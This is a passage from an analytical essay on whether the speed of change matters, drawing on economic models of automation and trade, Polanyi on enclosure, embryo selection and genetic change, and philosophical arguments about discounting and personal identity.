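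To put numbers on this, they fitted the model to published estimates of what happened to workers. Americans who held routine jobs in 1985 had 16 per cent less income growth by 2007 than similar workers in other jobs. An average worker in an industry exposed to Chinese imports lost about half a year's earnings in total between 1992 and 2007. These losses are measured. The rest of the results depend on the model as well:

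| Change | Workers leaving affected work each year | Best policy in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of routine jobs | 2.7% | A tax of 7.5–10% from 1985 to 1995, then phased out |
| Chinese imports | 1.8% | A tax of 5–10% from 1991 to 2000, then phased out |
| Colombia's trade reform of 1990 | 3% | A quarter of the original tariffs still in place in 2000 |

If workers move at 2.7 per cent a year, only about a quarter have moved after ten years and half after about 26, not counting those who retire. Colombia cut its effective tariffs by 37.5 per cent in two years. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that workers would have had to move at 20 per cent a year to justify cutting tariffs that fast. At that rate, half would have moved in three and a half years.

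Lehr and Restrepo find that slowing the use of a technology has different effects from slowing its invention. A small tax on use discourages only uses that were barely worth having, and the government can return the revenue to people. Slower invention makes every use more expensive and raises no revenue. In their model, faster invention is always an improvement once the best tax is in place. Even without a tax, they found no overall gain from slower progress in either automation or Chinese manufacturing.

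This result weakens a simple argument for slowing AI down. Evidence that workers need time is a reason to spread out the use of AI at work, but not by itself a reason to delay better models. But the result covers only lost income, so a model that is dangerous before commercial use would need a different analysis.

The result also can't show that speed leaves the final outcome unchanged, because Lehr and Restrepo assumed it does. In their model, technology always reaches the same final level, all the displaced workers eventually find better-paid work, and the transition does no lasting damage. Speed affects only how much people lose along the way.

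### Workers who adjust at different speeds

*Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) uses US census records of working-age men to compare the arrival of electrification and assembly lines in the early 1900s with the spread of computers and communications technology after 1980.

After 1900, employment grew quickly in the occupations most tied to manufacturing, and older and younger men moved into them to a similar extent. After 1980, wages in computer-intensive occupations rose within a decade, but employment in them began to catch up only after 2000. The total shift in employment over 40 years was half as large as in the manufacturing case, and almost all of it came from younger workers.

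Employers seem to have wanted people with computer skills long before enough of them were available, which suggests that employment did not rise slowly because the technology was slower. If employers had been slow to want these skills, wages and employment would both have risen slowly, but wages did not. Adão and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that computers and electricity became cheaper at similar rates.

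Adão and colleagues explain the delay by how different the new work was from the old. In 1900, the jobs in demand involved much the same mix of manual, routine and mental tasks as other jobs. By contrast, the mix was different in 1980, so experienced workers had more to relearn and employers had to wait for new generations. The evidence for 1900 is thinner, because nobody had recorded the tasks in detail and they had to use a classification from much later. The census also didn't ask about income before 1940, so they relied on separate figures showing that manufacturing wages rose little relative to others.

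This study mainly measures how quickly workers adjusted, which is what it means by "fast" and "slow". Faster adjustment is good for people here. In the model that Adão and colleagues built to match the data, letting experienced workers switch much more easily cut the loss from a slow transition by about a third. That figure comes from the model, but the differences in employment were measured directly.

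Workers adjusted faster after 1900 than they did after 1980, even though moving into manufacturing then often meant leaving the countryside for a city, and people had less insurance while they changed jobs. Modern societies therefore don't necessarily adjust faster. If AI creates new work that resembles what people already do, they may move into it quickly, but if the work requires unfamiliar skills, the adjustment could take another generation, even with better job searches and training. We can't tell from these two cases whether a different pace would have led to a different outcome, because the technologies were so different.

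### When a queue becomes permanent

*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which workers displaced by AI enter retraining, which can take only a limited number at a time. Faster adoption doesn't displace more workers in total, but it displaces them over a shorter period, so the courses fill up. Although the delay is temporary, some people become discouraged while waiting and leave the workforce permanently.

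Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 workers lose their jobs, retraining courses have room for ten people a year, and a tenth of those still waiting give up each year. If ten workers lose their jobs each year, nobody waits. If 50 lose them in each of two years, the queue takes more than seven years to clear, and about 26 people give up. Both economies end up equally automated, but the one that changed faster has about 26 fewer people in work. Having 50 retraining places a year would prevent this just as well as slowing the change.

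Levy Yeyati identifies a way in which the speed of a change could do permanent harm, and so alter the final outcome. This conclusion depends on the assumption that discouraged workers never return. Some people who leave the workforce do come back when employers are short of staff, and a government could pay for courses later, so whether workers return is partly a matter of policy. The size of the permanent harm depends on how often they do.

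### Automation against capital

Wages can also depend on whether machines become capable of new tasks faster than companies can build them. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation, which tends to lower wages, and capital accumulation, which raises them by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. If automation is too fast, wages may fall even though some tasks always need people.

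A small example with invented numbers shows how the race works. An economy has 60 workers and 40 machines, each able to do one task a day. At first machines can do 40 of every 100 tasks, so all 60 workers do tasks that need a person. Then an invention lets machines do 70 of every 100 tasks. Only 30 workers are now needed for tasks that machines can't do. The other 30 do tasks a machine could do, so employers won't pay a worker more than they would pay for a machine. Workers become scarce again only when there are 140 machines, because the economy then does 200 tasks a day, and the 30 per cent that still need a person occupy all 60 workers.

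If automation spreads over decades, companies have time to build enough machines to keep workers scarce, and wages may never fall. If it happens in a year, wages fall and then recover as companies build more machines. But when machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, 60 workers become scarce only if there are 540 machines, and when machines can do every task, workers do not become scarce however many machines companies build.

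In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulated how wages change when automation proceeds at different speeds. When full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before it is complete. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three years. In both cases, workers end up earning what capital doing the same work would earn. In another simulation, automation slows after an initial burst, and some tasks remain for people. Wages collapse almost as they do in the five-year case, but they recover once enough capital has built up.

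The speed of automation therefore determines how soon wages fall and whether they go through a temporary dip that slower automation would have avoided. Whether they recover depends on whether automation leaves any tasks that need people. If wages collapsed in the third year, it would be impossible to tell from wages alone whether the fall was temporary or permanent.

All of these results are derived from a model. Korinek and Suh chose the 20-year and five-year periods as scenarios, and nobody has yet observed an economy in which machines can do every task. The model also leaves out what a collapse in wages might do to a democracy before more machines are built. If the collapse let a small group take control, most workers might gain little from the recovery in the model.

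### Enclosure, industry and Polanyi

The economic historian Karl Polanyi made the best-known historical argument about speed in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He wrote that the rate of change "is often of no less importance than the direction", and argued that a government that cannot stop a change may still be able to decide how fast it happens.

Polanyi's main example was enclosure in Tudor England, where landlords fenced off open fields and turned much of the farmland over to sheep. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land, and the wool later supported an industry that employed many people. But families lost their homes and their share of the common land long before those jobs existed. From the 1490s to the 1640s, the Crown passed laws and set up commissions to hold enclosure back. Nineteenth-century historians thought this effort had failed, since enclosure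 went ahead. Polanyi replied that it had slowed the change and given the dispossessed time to find other work. In his view, England escaped grave damage only because the Crown slowed enclosure.

Polanyi is right that a policy that fails to prevent a change may still usefully delay it, but his evidence that the laws against enclosure did so is weaker. He reports that landlords got their servants onto juries and sometimes avoided a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field. He also accepts that the laws never seriously obstructed enclosure. If they were so easy to evade, they may not have slowed it much. Nobody knows how fast enclosure would have gone without them, because there is no equivalent country where the Crown didn't intervene to compare with England.

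Polanyi thought that speed could affect the outcome of a change, and wrote that faster enclosure might have turned a constructive change into a ruinous one. One of his examples of lasting harm was seventeenth-century Spain, where he says the soil never recovered from too much sheep farming. This example shows how hard it is to separate pace from amount. The soil may have eroded because the number of sheep grew too fast for farmers to notice the damage and stop, or because there were too many sheep for the land, however slowly their number had grown.

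He described the Industrial Revolution, about 150 years later, as a similar catastrophe, but one without comparable protection for the people it uprooted. Families crowded into new towns with dreadful housing. On most estimates, British wages lagged well behind output for the first few decades of the nineteenth century and then rose strongly. For the country, this looks like a temporary hardship, but the people who died in those towns before conditions improved never benefited from the later gains.

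Polanyi also blamed the collapse of European civilisation in the twentieth century on the attempt to let markets regulate themselves. This is a much larger claim of lasting harm, but it is mostly about the kind of society people were building. A slower move to the same unregulated market might have led to the same collapse.

Later industrialisers provide a better comparison. South Korea went from a poor, largely agricultural country in 1960 to a rich industrial one in about four decades, a change that took Britain well over a century. Despite the faster pace, it ended up with roughly similar wealth and life expectancy. However, South Korea could copy vaccines, sewers and labour laws that earlier countries had taken generations to develop. No country has yet automated all human work, so there are no existing solutions to copy.

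The comparison leaves open whether the speed of the change did lasting damage in South Korea. The country's birth rate has fallen to among the lowest in the world, and some sociologists think one reason is that family life could not adapt to such rapid change. But birth rates have also fallen very low in Italy and Spain, which changed more slowly, so speed is at most part of the explanation.

Climate change may be the strongest example of an earlier acceleration causing permanent harm because of its speed. Industrial countries have warmed the planet in the time it takes many trees and large animals to produce only a few generations. The evolutionary models suggest that some species could have adapted to the same warming over thousands of years. Species that die out will not return even if temperatures stop rising. As with the bacteria, the evidence that speed changes the outcome is strongest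 in cases where something can die out.

### Sorting the cases

| Effect of speed | Case | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the end state | Antibiotic resistance (Lindsey and colleagues) | Measured in a controlled experiment |
| Changed the end state | Workers who give up on retraining (Levy Yeyati) | Derived; assumes that they never return |
| Changed only the cost of getting there | Taxes on automation and trade (Lehr and Restrepo) | Derived from a model fitted to measured losses |
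| Changed only the cost of getting there | A race between automation and capital (Korinek and Suh) | Derived; the level of automation sets the destination |
| Cannot tell | Manufacturing and computers (Adão and colleagues) | Measured, but for two different technologies |
| Cannot tell | Sub-second crashes (Johnson and colleagues; Henrichs and colleagues) | Measured events, disputed cause |
| Cannot tell | Enclosure and industrialisation | Historical, with no slower or faster twin |

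The economic models in the middle of the table are weak evidence that speed changes only the cost of a change and not its end state. The end state in these models was fixed before the speed was varied, and they leave out the bankruptcies, coups and wars from which a society might not recover. They therefore could not have shown an effect of speed on the end state, even if one exists in real economies. Speed did affect the end state for the bacteria, in a setting where a population that falls too far behind the change dies.

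## Accelerated genetic change as a comparison

Genes also influence what each new generation cares about, and technology may soon change genes much faster than nature has. People who fear AI because it would bring unfamiliar minds too quickly should therefore consider whether they also fear children whose parents chose or edited their DNA. If they don't, either the two cases differ in a way that matters or their fear isn't about speed and strangeness.

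### How fast genes change on their own

The anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues argued in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007) that human evolution has sped up. They searched the DNA of living people for variants that had become common so recently that they had probably helped their carriers survive or have children, and found hundreds from the last 40,000 years. When such a variant spreads, the DNA around it spreads too, which reduces variation, so if selection had always worked at this rate, people today would have at most a tenth of the genetic variation they do. LabOnline's *The evolutionary fast lane* (2007) reports that Hawks's team put the rate over the past 5,000 years at roughly 100 times that of any earlier period.

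Hawks's *How human evolution has been speeding up* gives two reasons for the acceleration. Farming, herding and migration exposed people to new foods and diseases, and a population more than a hundred times larger produced many more useful mutations. Genetic change was therefore partly a response to cultural change. For example, selection favoured the ability to digest milk in adulthood only where people kept dairy animals.

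Ancient DNA gives a more direct view. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. For each genetic variant, they tested whether knowing when people lived helped predict how common the variant was, after allowing for how closely the people were related. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly pushed a variant in one direction. This fits Hawks's acceleration, but Akbari and colleagues also offer another explanation, which is that selection may often have changed direction in the past, so few variants ever spread to everyone.

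They also looked at *polygenic scores*, which add up the tiny effects of many variants to predict a trait. The score that predicts intelligence-test results today rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. This doesn't mean that selection favoured intelligence, since such tests didn't exist in the Bronze Age and many of the same variants also affect body fat and diabetes risk. Hawks adds that a score built from data on living people may work badly for ancient ones.

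Even taken at face value, the change was slow. Assuming 29 years per generation, it was about 0.2 per cent of a standard deviation per generation. That is roughly a tenth of the lowest rate at which Pagel and colleagues thought a typical species might start to fall behind its environment.

### Whether culture is much faster

Researchers who have measured cultural and genetic change disagree about how much their rates differ. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compares 573 measurements of change in objects, such as the length of arrowheads and the thickness of pots, with 503 of change in animals' bodies. Over one year, the objects typically changed by 2.2 per cent and the animals by about 1.5 per cent. Over 1,000 years, the figures were 42 and 6 per cent.

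In both groups, change looks slower when measured over longer periods, because some of it reverses and cancels out. Perreault's typical cultural rate is 63 times higher when measured over one year than over 1,000 years, even if nothing has accelerated. Anyone who compares the last few years of AI with the whole of prehistory could mistake this effect for a speed-up. Hanson's growth figures are probably less affected, because economic output has mostly moved in one direction.

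In 2020, Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues found no such advantage for culture. They tracked traits in 17,094 American hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 novels and 170,577 medical articles, according to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*. These traits changed about as fast as those of Darwin's finches, two species of moth and a snail. Leroi's explanation for music was that listeners like what they know, so the music stays much the same even as the songs change. Guitar rock, for example, goes out of fashion and then comes back.

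Part of the disagreement comes from the units. Perreault measured proportional change. According to Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn't evolving that quickly*, Lambert's team used *haldanes*, which compare a change with how much individuals already differ. If every pot in a village has walls between 5 and 6 millimetres thick, a rise to 7 millimetres is modest as a proportion but very large in haldanes. Lambert's team also chose animals that biologists already knew to evolve quickly.

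Neither result suggests that human genes change quickly. Moths can breed every year, but a human generation takes 25 years or more, and Perreault found that culture changed faster even when measured per generation. Neither study measured values, so they don't show how quickly a society might come to reject slavery or stop respecting its elders.

### Choosing embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A company can read each embryo's DNA, calculate its polygenic scores, and let the parents pick. The expected gain follows from three numbers. Take a trait such as IQ, with a standard deviation of 15 points, a score that explains 10 per cent of the differences between people, and ten embryos:

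1. If the score explains 10 per cent of the variance, its predictions have a standard deviation of √0.10 × 15, or about 4.7 points, across the population.
2. Siblings share parents, so the variance among their scores is only half as large. This leaves √(0.10/2) × 15, or about 3.4 points.
3. The highest of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

The expected gain is therefore 1.54 × √(0.10/2) × 15, or about 5 points over a randomly chosen embryo. Doubling the number of embryos would add less than one point and a half, whereas a score that explained four times as much variance would double the gain. The same formula roughly reproduces the main published estimates:

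| Variance the score explains | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Where the figure matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.5 points | 3.3 points | Estimate of Karavani and colleagues |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | The example above |
| 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 | Claim by the company Nucleus |
| 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 | Ceiling calculated by Gwern |

The lowest estimate comes from Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*. They stress that individual results vary widely, and in large families the child with the highest score for height usually isn't the tallest. The highest estimate comes from the independent writer Gwern, who calculated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* what a perfect score based on common variants could do.

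Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that in September Nucleus claimed a much bigger number, 14 IQ points, for its latest model. That is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos, and the expected gain over an average embryo is half that, or 7 points. Turley and colleagues had already warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that such a gap can be large even when a score predicts little, and that customers should look at the expected gain.

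A week before Nucleus made its claim, an American advertising watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately identify which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not use polygenic screening yet, but the business is still growing. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* lists Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus as sellers. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reports that Herasight's tests cover height, longevity and IQ. The evidence still comes mostly from models, because the first known child from polygenic screening was born in 2020.

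One round of selection from ten embryos would raise a score by about 1.1 standard deviations, more than natural selection raised the intelligence score in 10,000 years. Only families that use selection would see this gain, but if every American IVF baby, about one birth in 40, were selected this way, the national average would still rise more than ten times faster per generation than the average in the ancient DNA did.

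A gain of 5 IQ points per generation for selected children is slower than ordinary cultural change can be. During much of the twentieth century, average IQ scores rose by around three points a decade in many countries, far too quickly for genes to be the cause. So someone who fears AI because of its speed has little reason to fear embryo selection as it works today.

### Selection without growing up

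*Iterated embryo selection* would be much faster. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Only the last embryos would grow into children, so the laboratory could complete many generations of selection in a fraction of one childhood. According to the reference article *Iterated embryo selection*, this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations. Carl Shulman proposed the method and later developed it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014), they expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

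If a round took six months, five rounds would take two and a half years instead of 125. That is a 50-fold speed-up, the same factor as in Hanson's forecast for the economy. Five rounds at 5 points each would add up to 25 points, but the real gain would be smaller because each round uses up some of the variation and the score becomes less reliable for combinations of variants that nobody alive has.

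Nobody can do this with human cells in 2026, as far as is publicly known. Laboratories can score embryos, and they have bred mice from eggs made from stem cells. The main obstacle is that they cannot yet make normal human eggs and sperm this way. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University used skin cells and emptied donor eggs to make human eggs that they could fertilise. About 9 per cent of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and they had abnormal chromosomes.

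Editing could also change genes without waiting many generations for a variant to spread. Akbari and colleagues found that a variant of the gene CCR5, which protects people with two copies against HIV, rose from about 2 to 8 per cent of West Eurasians over roughly 4,000 years. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui tried to give twins the same protection by editing them as embryos, and he later went to prison.

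Editing a trait like intelligence would be far harder. Akbari and colleagues had to remove hundreds of places in the genome from the scores for test results, income and schooling before the signs of selection disappeared. An editor would have to make many small changes without causing damage elsewhere. In 2025, the start-ups Preventive and Manhattan Genomics said they would work on editing embryos to prevent disease, but neither had announced a pregnancy by the end of the year. Three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium that year.

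Fast genetic change also makes it easier to commit to a mistake. One variant of the gene TYK2 rose in frequency from almost nothing to about 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell back to 3 per cent. People with two copies are highly vulnerable to tuberculosis, which may have spread while the variant was declining. If parents could have chosen embryos 4,000 years ago, they might well have picked this variant on the best evidence of the time.

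### The farm foxes

An experiment in Siberia suggests how quickly breeding can change temperament. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness with Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the project. The team tested how each young fox reacted to people and let only the friendliest breed, at most about one female in five and far fewer males. Trut reported that after ten generations 18 per cent of pups belonged to a new "elite" class, which whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. The share rose to 35 per cent by the twentieth generation and to over 70 per cent by 1999. The team also bred a line of foxes for aggression.

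The experiment became famous for the further claim that tame foxes also developed floppy ears, curly tails and spotted coats. Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this in 2020 by showing that the founding foxes descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Some of those farm foxes were already tame or spotted decades before Belyaev started. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for how wild animals become domestic, or for the idea that tameness brings a set of other traits with it.

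The evidence for the change in temperament is stronger, because the tame and aggressive foxes came from similar farm stock and diverged through selective breeding. Earlier breeding on the farms may still have made the change faster than it would have been with wild foxes.

Foxes can breed at one year old, so the 30 to 35 generations up to 1999 took 40 years. The same number of human generations would take more than 750 years. Iterated selection could fit ten generations into five years. However, it would have to rely on a DNA score for temperament, while the fox breeders could watch how each animal behaved.

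### The four senses applied

Genetic change and AI can each differ from ordinary change in the four ways described at the start:

| Sense | Human genetic change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Range of outcomes | New mixtures of human variants; wider with many rounds or new edits | No inherited human biology |
| Mechanism | Deliberate choice of DNA, then birth and upbringing | Training, copying and retraining |
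| Who steers | Many parents, guided by a few companies' scores | A few developers |
| Critical rate | New generations made before the last has grown up | New versions built before people understand the last |

Ordinary embryo selection hardly widens the range of possible people, since the parents could have had the same child by chance. Many rounds of selection could produce people unlike anyone who has lived, much as breeders produced dogs unlike any wolf. Even then, human biology would still shape these people's values, except to the extent that editing had weakened its influence. People who fear strangeness therefore have reason to worry about where genetic change might lead, but much less reason to worry about the children it could produce soon.

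Choosing embryos replaces part of natural selection with human judgement and leaves the rest of inheritance unchanged. Unlike an AI model, the resulting adult cannot be retrained or copied. If parents all relied on the same company's score, a generation might still share some faults, as copies of one AI model do.

**Steering.** The foxes are most worrying here, because a government that could select human embryos for obedience might produce people who found it hard to resist. That would be unacceptable even if it happened slowly. For this reason, a person who fears AI in a dictator's hands should fear genetic change there too. Parents who choose separately are less dangerous, partly because they want different things.

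The speed of deliberate genetic change is more likely to be limited by how long it takes to notice a mistake than by the maximum sustainable rate from evolutionary biology. That rate is the wrong test because it applies to a species adapting to a changing environment, and breeders routinely exceed it by controlling which animals reproduce and keeping them alive. If a variant causes depression at age 30, people who select once per generation will learn of it after about one round. People who run ten rounds in five years may have built it into every embryo by the time they find out. Developers who train each AI on the output of the previous one run a similar risk.

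Many people treat edited children and AI alike, and governments have been stricter about edited children. More than 70 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. This counts against Hanson's suspicion that people fear AI mainly out of loyalty to biological minds, although many of these laws exist to protect the child from botched editing.

### Twenty years of growing up

Engineered children would still take about twenty years to grow up, among people who were already there. During that time, parents could notice problems, schools could adapt, and legislators could decide whether to allow more. Much of this protection comes from the delay, so the difference between this and AI looks like one of speed.

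Childhood includes a relationship as well as a delay, and slowing AI down would provide only the delay. Suppose a company took twenty years to train each AI in a locked building. People outside would have more time to prepare, but the AI would not grow up depending on them. Now suppose an engineered child could become an adult in one year. Most of a normal upbringing would be lost if only the child's body grew faster, but if everyone who raised the child sped up as well, they could still give twenty years' worth of care and argument.

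A company could perhaps raise an AI in a family, but it could then copy that AI a million times by the next morning, whereas twenty years of good parenting produce one adult. Births limit the number of engineered people, while only the supply of computers limits the number of AIs. If one in a hundred of the world's 130 million yearly births were engineered, there would be about 26 million such people after twenty years, in a world of eight billion. Engineered people would also need food, rest and other people's company, which would give them reasons to keep the world fit for humans.

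Engineered people could still do harm. Children brought up to despise their neighbours often grow up despising them, and if nearly all children were engineered, they would learn as much from each other as from their elders. But the usual reasons for trusting the next generation apply to them, so a person can fear AI more than engineered children without being prejudiced against machines.

### A safer route than AI?

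Some people who fear AI want genetic enhancement instead. Yudkowsky has argued that humanity should stop building more powerful AI and try to make people smarter, so they have a better chance of aligning AI later. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes reproductive genetics, also thinks smarter humans could reduce the danger, though he has discussed ways they might increase it.

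A small rise in average IQ can considerably increase the share of people with very high scores. If every child gained 5 IQ points, the share scoring above 145 would nearly triple, assuming the spread stayed the same. If only one child in 40 did, the share would rise by about 5 per cent.

The most obvious objection to genetic enhancement is that it would take too long. A child conceived next year is unlikely to be doing research before 2050, so the delay of a year or two that Amodei hopes for would be far too short. Enhancement could help with alignment only if AI progress is slow or governments hold it back for decades. Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Advocates can reply that smarter people would be more likely to see the danger, but many very able people are already building AI while warning about its dangers.

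Other critics object to enhancement itself. A score for intelligence leaves out kindness and good judgement, and selecting strongly for intelligence could damage these or other traits the score omits. Existing scores also work less well for people without European ancestry, and rich families would probably benefit first. In the twentieth century, American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people in the name of better breeding, so critics have reason to distrust promises that enhancement will remain voluntary.

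These objections are weaker against parents who choose among a few embryos, but the argument that their choices would help with AI is weaker too. A large change within one generation would require iterated selection or extensive editing. Those methods would skip the intermediate generations, whose development into adulthood could show what had gone wrong, and so remove much of what makes genetic change seem safer than AI.

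## Whether it matters that the change comes within our lifetimes

Suppose AI and ordinary history would both lead to the same society, with values we would find very strange, but AI would take ten years instead of 500. Since the end state is the same, we could object only to how soon it arrives. Most people would object strongly, but some of their reasons are better than others.

### Caring less about later losses

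Economists usually count a future loss for less than the same loss today, reducing it by a fixed percentage, the *discount rate*, for every year of delay. At 2 per cent a year, a loss ten years away has about 82 per cent of the weight of a present one. A loss 500 years away has 0.005 per cent, so a million deaths then would count as much as 50 now. The blog post *How much is our distant future worth* says this rapid decline helps explain why some economists are cautious about spending now to prevent very distant losses, including some from climate change. Under this method, AI could turn a negligible loss into a serious one just by making it happen sooner.

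Hanson granted part of this in an earlier post on value drift. He wrote that faster change can make drift worse for people with intermediate discount rates. The same loss at two dates shows why the rate has to be intermediate:

| Discount rate per year | Weight if 10 years away | Weight if 500 years away | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | none |
| 0.1% | 99% | 61% | 38 points |
| 2% | 82% | 0.005% | 82 points |
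| 10% | 39% | practically none | 39 points |
| 50% | 1.7% | practically none | 1.7 points |

People who don't discount at all mind both losses equally, and very impatient people hardly mind either.

Hanson added that an altruist's discount rate should follow the actual rate of change rather than calendar time. Suppose people discount by 2 per cent for each year's worth of change at the old pace. If change becomes 50 times faster, the next ten years will contain 500 years' worth of change, and a loss at the end of the decade will again have 0.005 per cent of the weight of the same loss today. Discounting would then give nobody a reason to fear the same changes more if they came faster.

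Whether Hanson is right depends on why people discount in the first place. A standard formula, which goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey, splits the rate into two parts:

r = δ + ηg.

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. δ is pure impatience, a preference for earlier wellbeing just for being earlier. If growth becomes 50 times faster, ηg also rises 50-fold, as Hanson's rule requires, but there is no reason for δ to change. Suppose δ is 0.5 per cent, η is 1 and g is 1.5 per cent, so the discount rate is 2 per cent. A loss after ten years of fast change would then weigh about 12 times as much as a loss after 500 years of slow change, though both weights would be tiny. Ramsey himself thought impatience about wellbeing was indefensible. If δ is zero, the formula matches Hanson's rule exactly.

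However, the growth part of the formula applies only to losses of money. Losing a thousand pounds hurts a rich person less than a poor one, but a rich person who dies loses just as much. Growth also justifies discounting only if the people who suffer the loss have become richer. If the economy booms while AI-run companies take over people's land, the former owners may be no better off. So this argument for Hanson's rule doesn't cover the losses people fear most from AI.

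People may also discount the future because they care less about those more remote from them. If a generation lasts 25 years, a rate of 2 per cent a year gives each generation 61 per cent of the weight of the one before. After 20 generations, or 500 years, this again leaves 0.005 per cent. But if remoteness is the reason for discounting, the discount should grow as new generations are born, and most of the people who would suffer a loss in ten years' time are already alive. Releasing 40 new versions of an AI wouldn't make them any more remote from us, though Hanson might count each version as a generation.

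Sung (2023), in *Time Bias and Altruism*, notes that people can also favour the near future on someone else's behalf, caring more about what happens to that person soon than much later. This bias, too, depends on when events happen in the person's life, not on how fast technology changes.

Hanson's rule is reasonable for losses to strangers in the distant future but not for losses to ourselves. Even if he is wrong, discounting implies only that the same loss matters more when it comes sooner. It also doesn't help people who care about the distant future as much as the present. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2007 that caring more about the distant future probably makes policies that favour markets, economic growth and innovation more desirable.

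### Living to see the end of it

Nobody alive at the start of a 500-year change sees the end of it. People with the old values die of old age, and people who grew up with newer values move into their homes. After a ten-year change, more than nine in ten of the people alive today would still be alive, and many would still want their homes. If AIs killed everyone at that point, a person who is 30 now and would have lived to 80 would lose 40 years of life. A slow change could also end with no humans, but it wouldn't have to cut anyone's life short, because the population could dwindle through low birth rates.

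It is hard even to say whom the slow version would harm. Who is born depends on who meets whom and when, so 500 years of different customs would lead to different people being born. The people living with the strange values would not have existed otherwise, and if their lives were worth living, it is unclear that the change harmed them. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*. The problem doesn't arise for people who already exist and stand to lose their homes.

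This objection is about harm, not strange values. Some newcomers might have beliefs and tastes we can't understand but leave our homes, savings and safety alone, while others might share our religion and taste in music but want our land. Only the second group gives us this reason to object. The Normans who conquered England in 1066 were Christians like the English, but within about 20 years they had taken nearly all the large estates.

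The objection applies just as much to humans who change quickly. In Hanson's fast human future, unaligned descendants are alive at the same time as us and more powerful than us. The objection would apply even without acceleration if medicine let people live much longer. A 500-year change would take up an eighth of a 4,000-year life, just as a ten-year change takes up an eighth of an 80-year life, so ordinary cultural drift could dispossess such long-lived people even without AI.

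A change within our lifetimes may feel different in kind because each person either lives to see the end of it or doesn't. For a society, though, the overlap between the change and people's lifetimes is a matter of degree. At ten times the original speed, the change would take 50 years, and many of today's children and young adults would see it finish. At 50 times, nearly everyone would. The harm itself, killing people or taking their property, is also familiar. The overlap therefore supports the claim that fast change does more harm, but not that it is a different kind of change. That harm could be enormous, and avoiding it could be reason enough to slow down.

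Change within our lifetimes also weakens one of Hanson's arguments against control. According to Lantz, Hanson told Grace that it would be neither feasible nor fair to stop our descendants from choosing what to become. He said it would have gone badly if people in 1960 had permanently limited computers to the kinds they approved of. Grace replied that those people did build the computers they wanted at the time. Her reply matters more when change is fast, because people who want a say in the next ten years are mostly looking after their own lives, rather than ruling over people who will live 500 years from now.

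### Small steps taken quickly

Aaronson identifies with his two-year-old self through the selves in between. Hanson replies that AI will also change in small steps, which raises the question of whether a chain of small steps is enough to identify with what is at the other end.

Aaronson's example combines two relations that Parfit separated in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Parfit's terms, a person at two times is psychologically *connected* to the extent that particular memories, intentions, beliefs and desires carry over directly from one time to the other. The two are *continuous* if a chain of strongly connected stages joins them, even if nothing carries over from the first stage to the last. Aaronson and the two-year-old are continuous but barely connected.

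A chain of small steps is continuous whether each step takes a year or an hour, so if continuity is all Aaronson wants, Hanson has mostly answered him. Speed matters only in Parfit's definition of a strong connection, which requires that, over any day, at least half as many connections hold as hold over a day in nearly every actual person's life. Suppose people keep 95 per cent of what they care about from one year to the next. After 50 years they will have kept about 8 per cent. Someone who changed 50 times as fast would fall to 8 per cent in one year, but would still keep over 99 per cent from each day to the next. To lose half in a day, a person would have to change about 5,000 times as fast as normal.

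The result is different if the steps are human generations. With Aaronson's figure of 1 per cent per generation, children would still keep more than half of their parents' values if change were 50 times faster, but only about 37 per cent if it were 100 times faster. If they must keep at least half, the limit is about 69 times the original speed, which lies between Hanson's two forecasts. AI versions need not reach such a limit at any speed, because developers can release smaller updates more often. Hanson's reply could therefore be true of AI versions but not of parents and children. The 1 per cent and the one half are both arbitrary, so 69 is not a prediction. But if the links between human generations matter and need some minimum strength, there is a critical rate of change.

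Parfit thought connectedness mattered more than continuity. He argued that people can rationally care less about their own distant future because they are less connected to it, and he called this a discount rate based on weakening connection, not on time. This is close to Hanson's rule for altruists, applied to one life. But it counts against the reassurance Hanson offered Aaronson, because if concern depends on connection, people have reason to care less about successors who have kept little of what they value, even if each change along the way was small.

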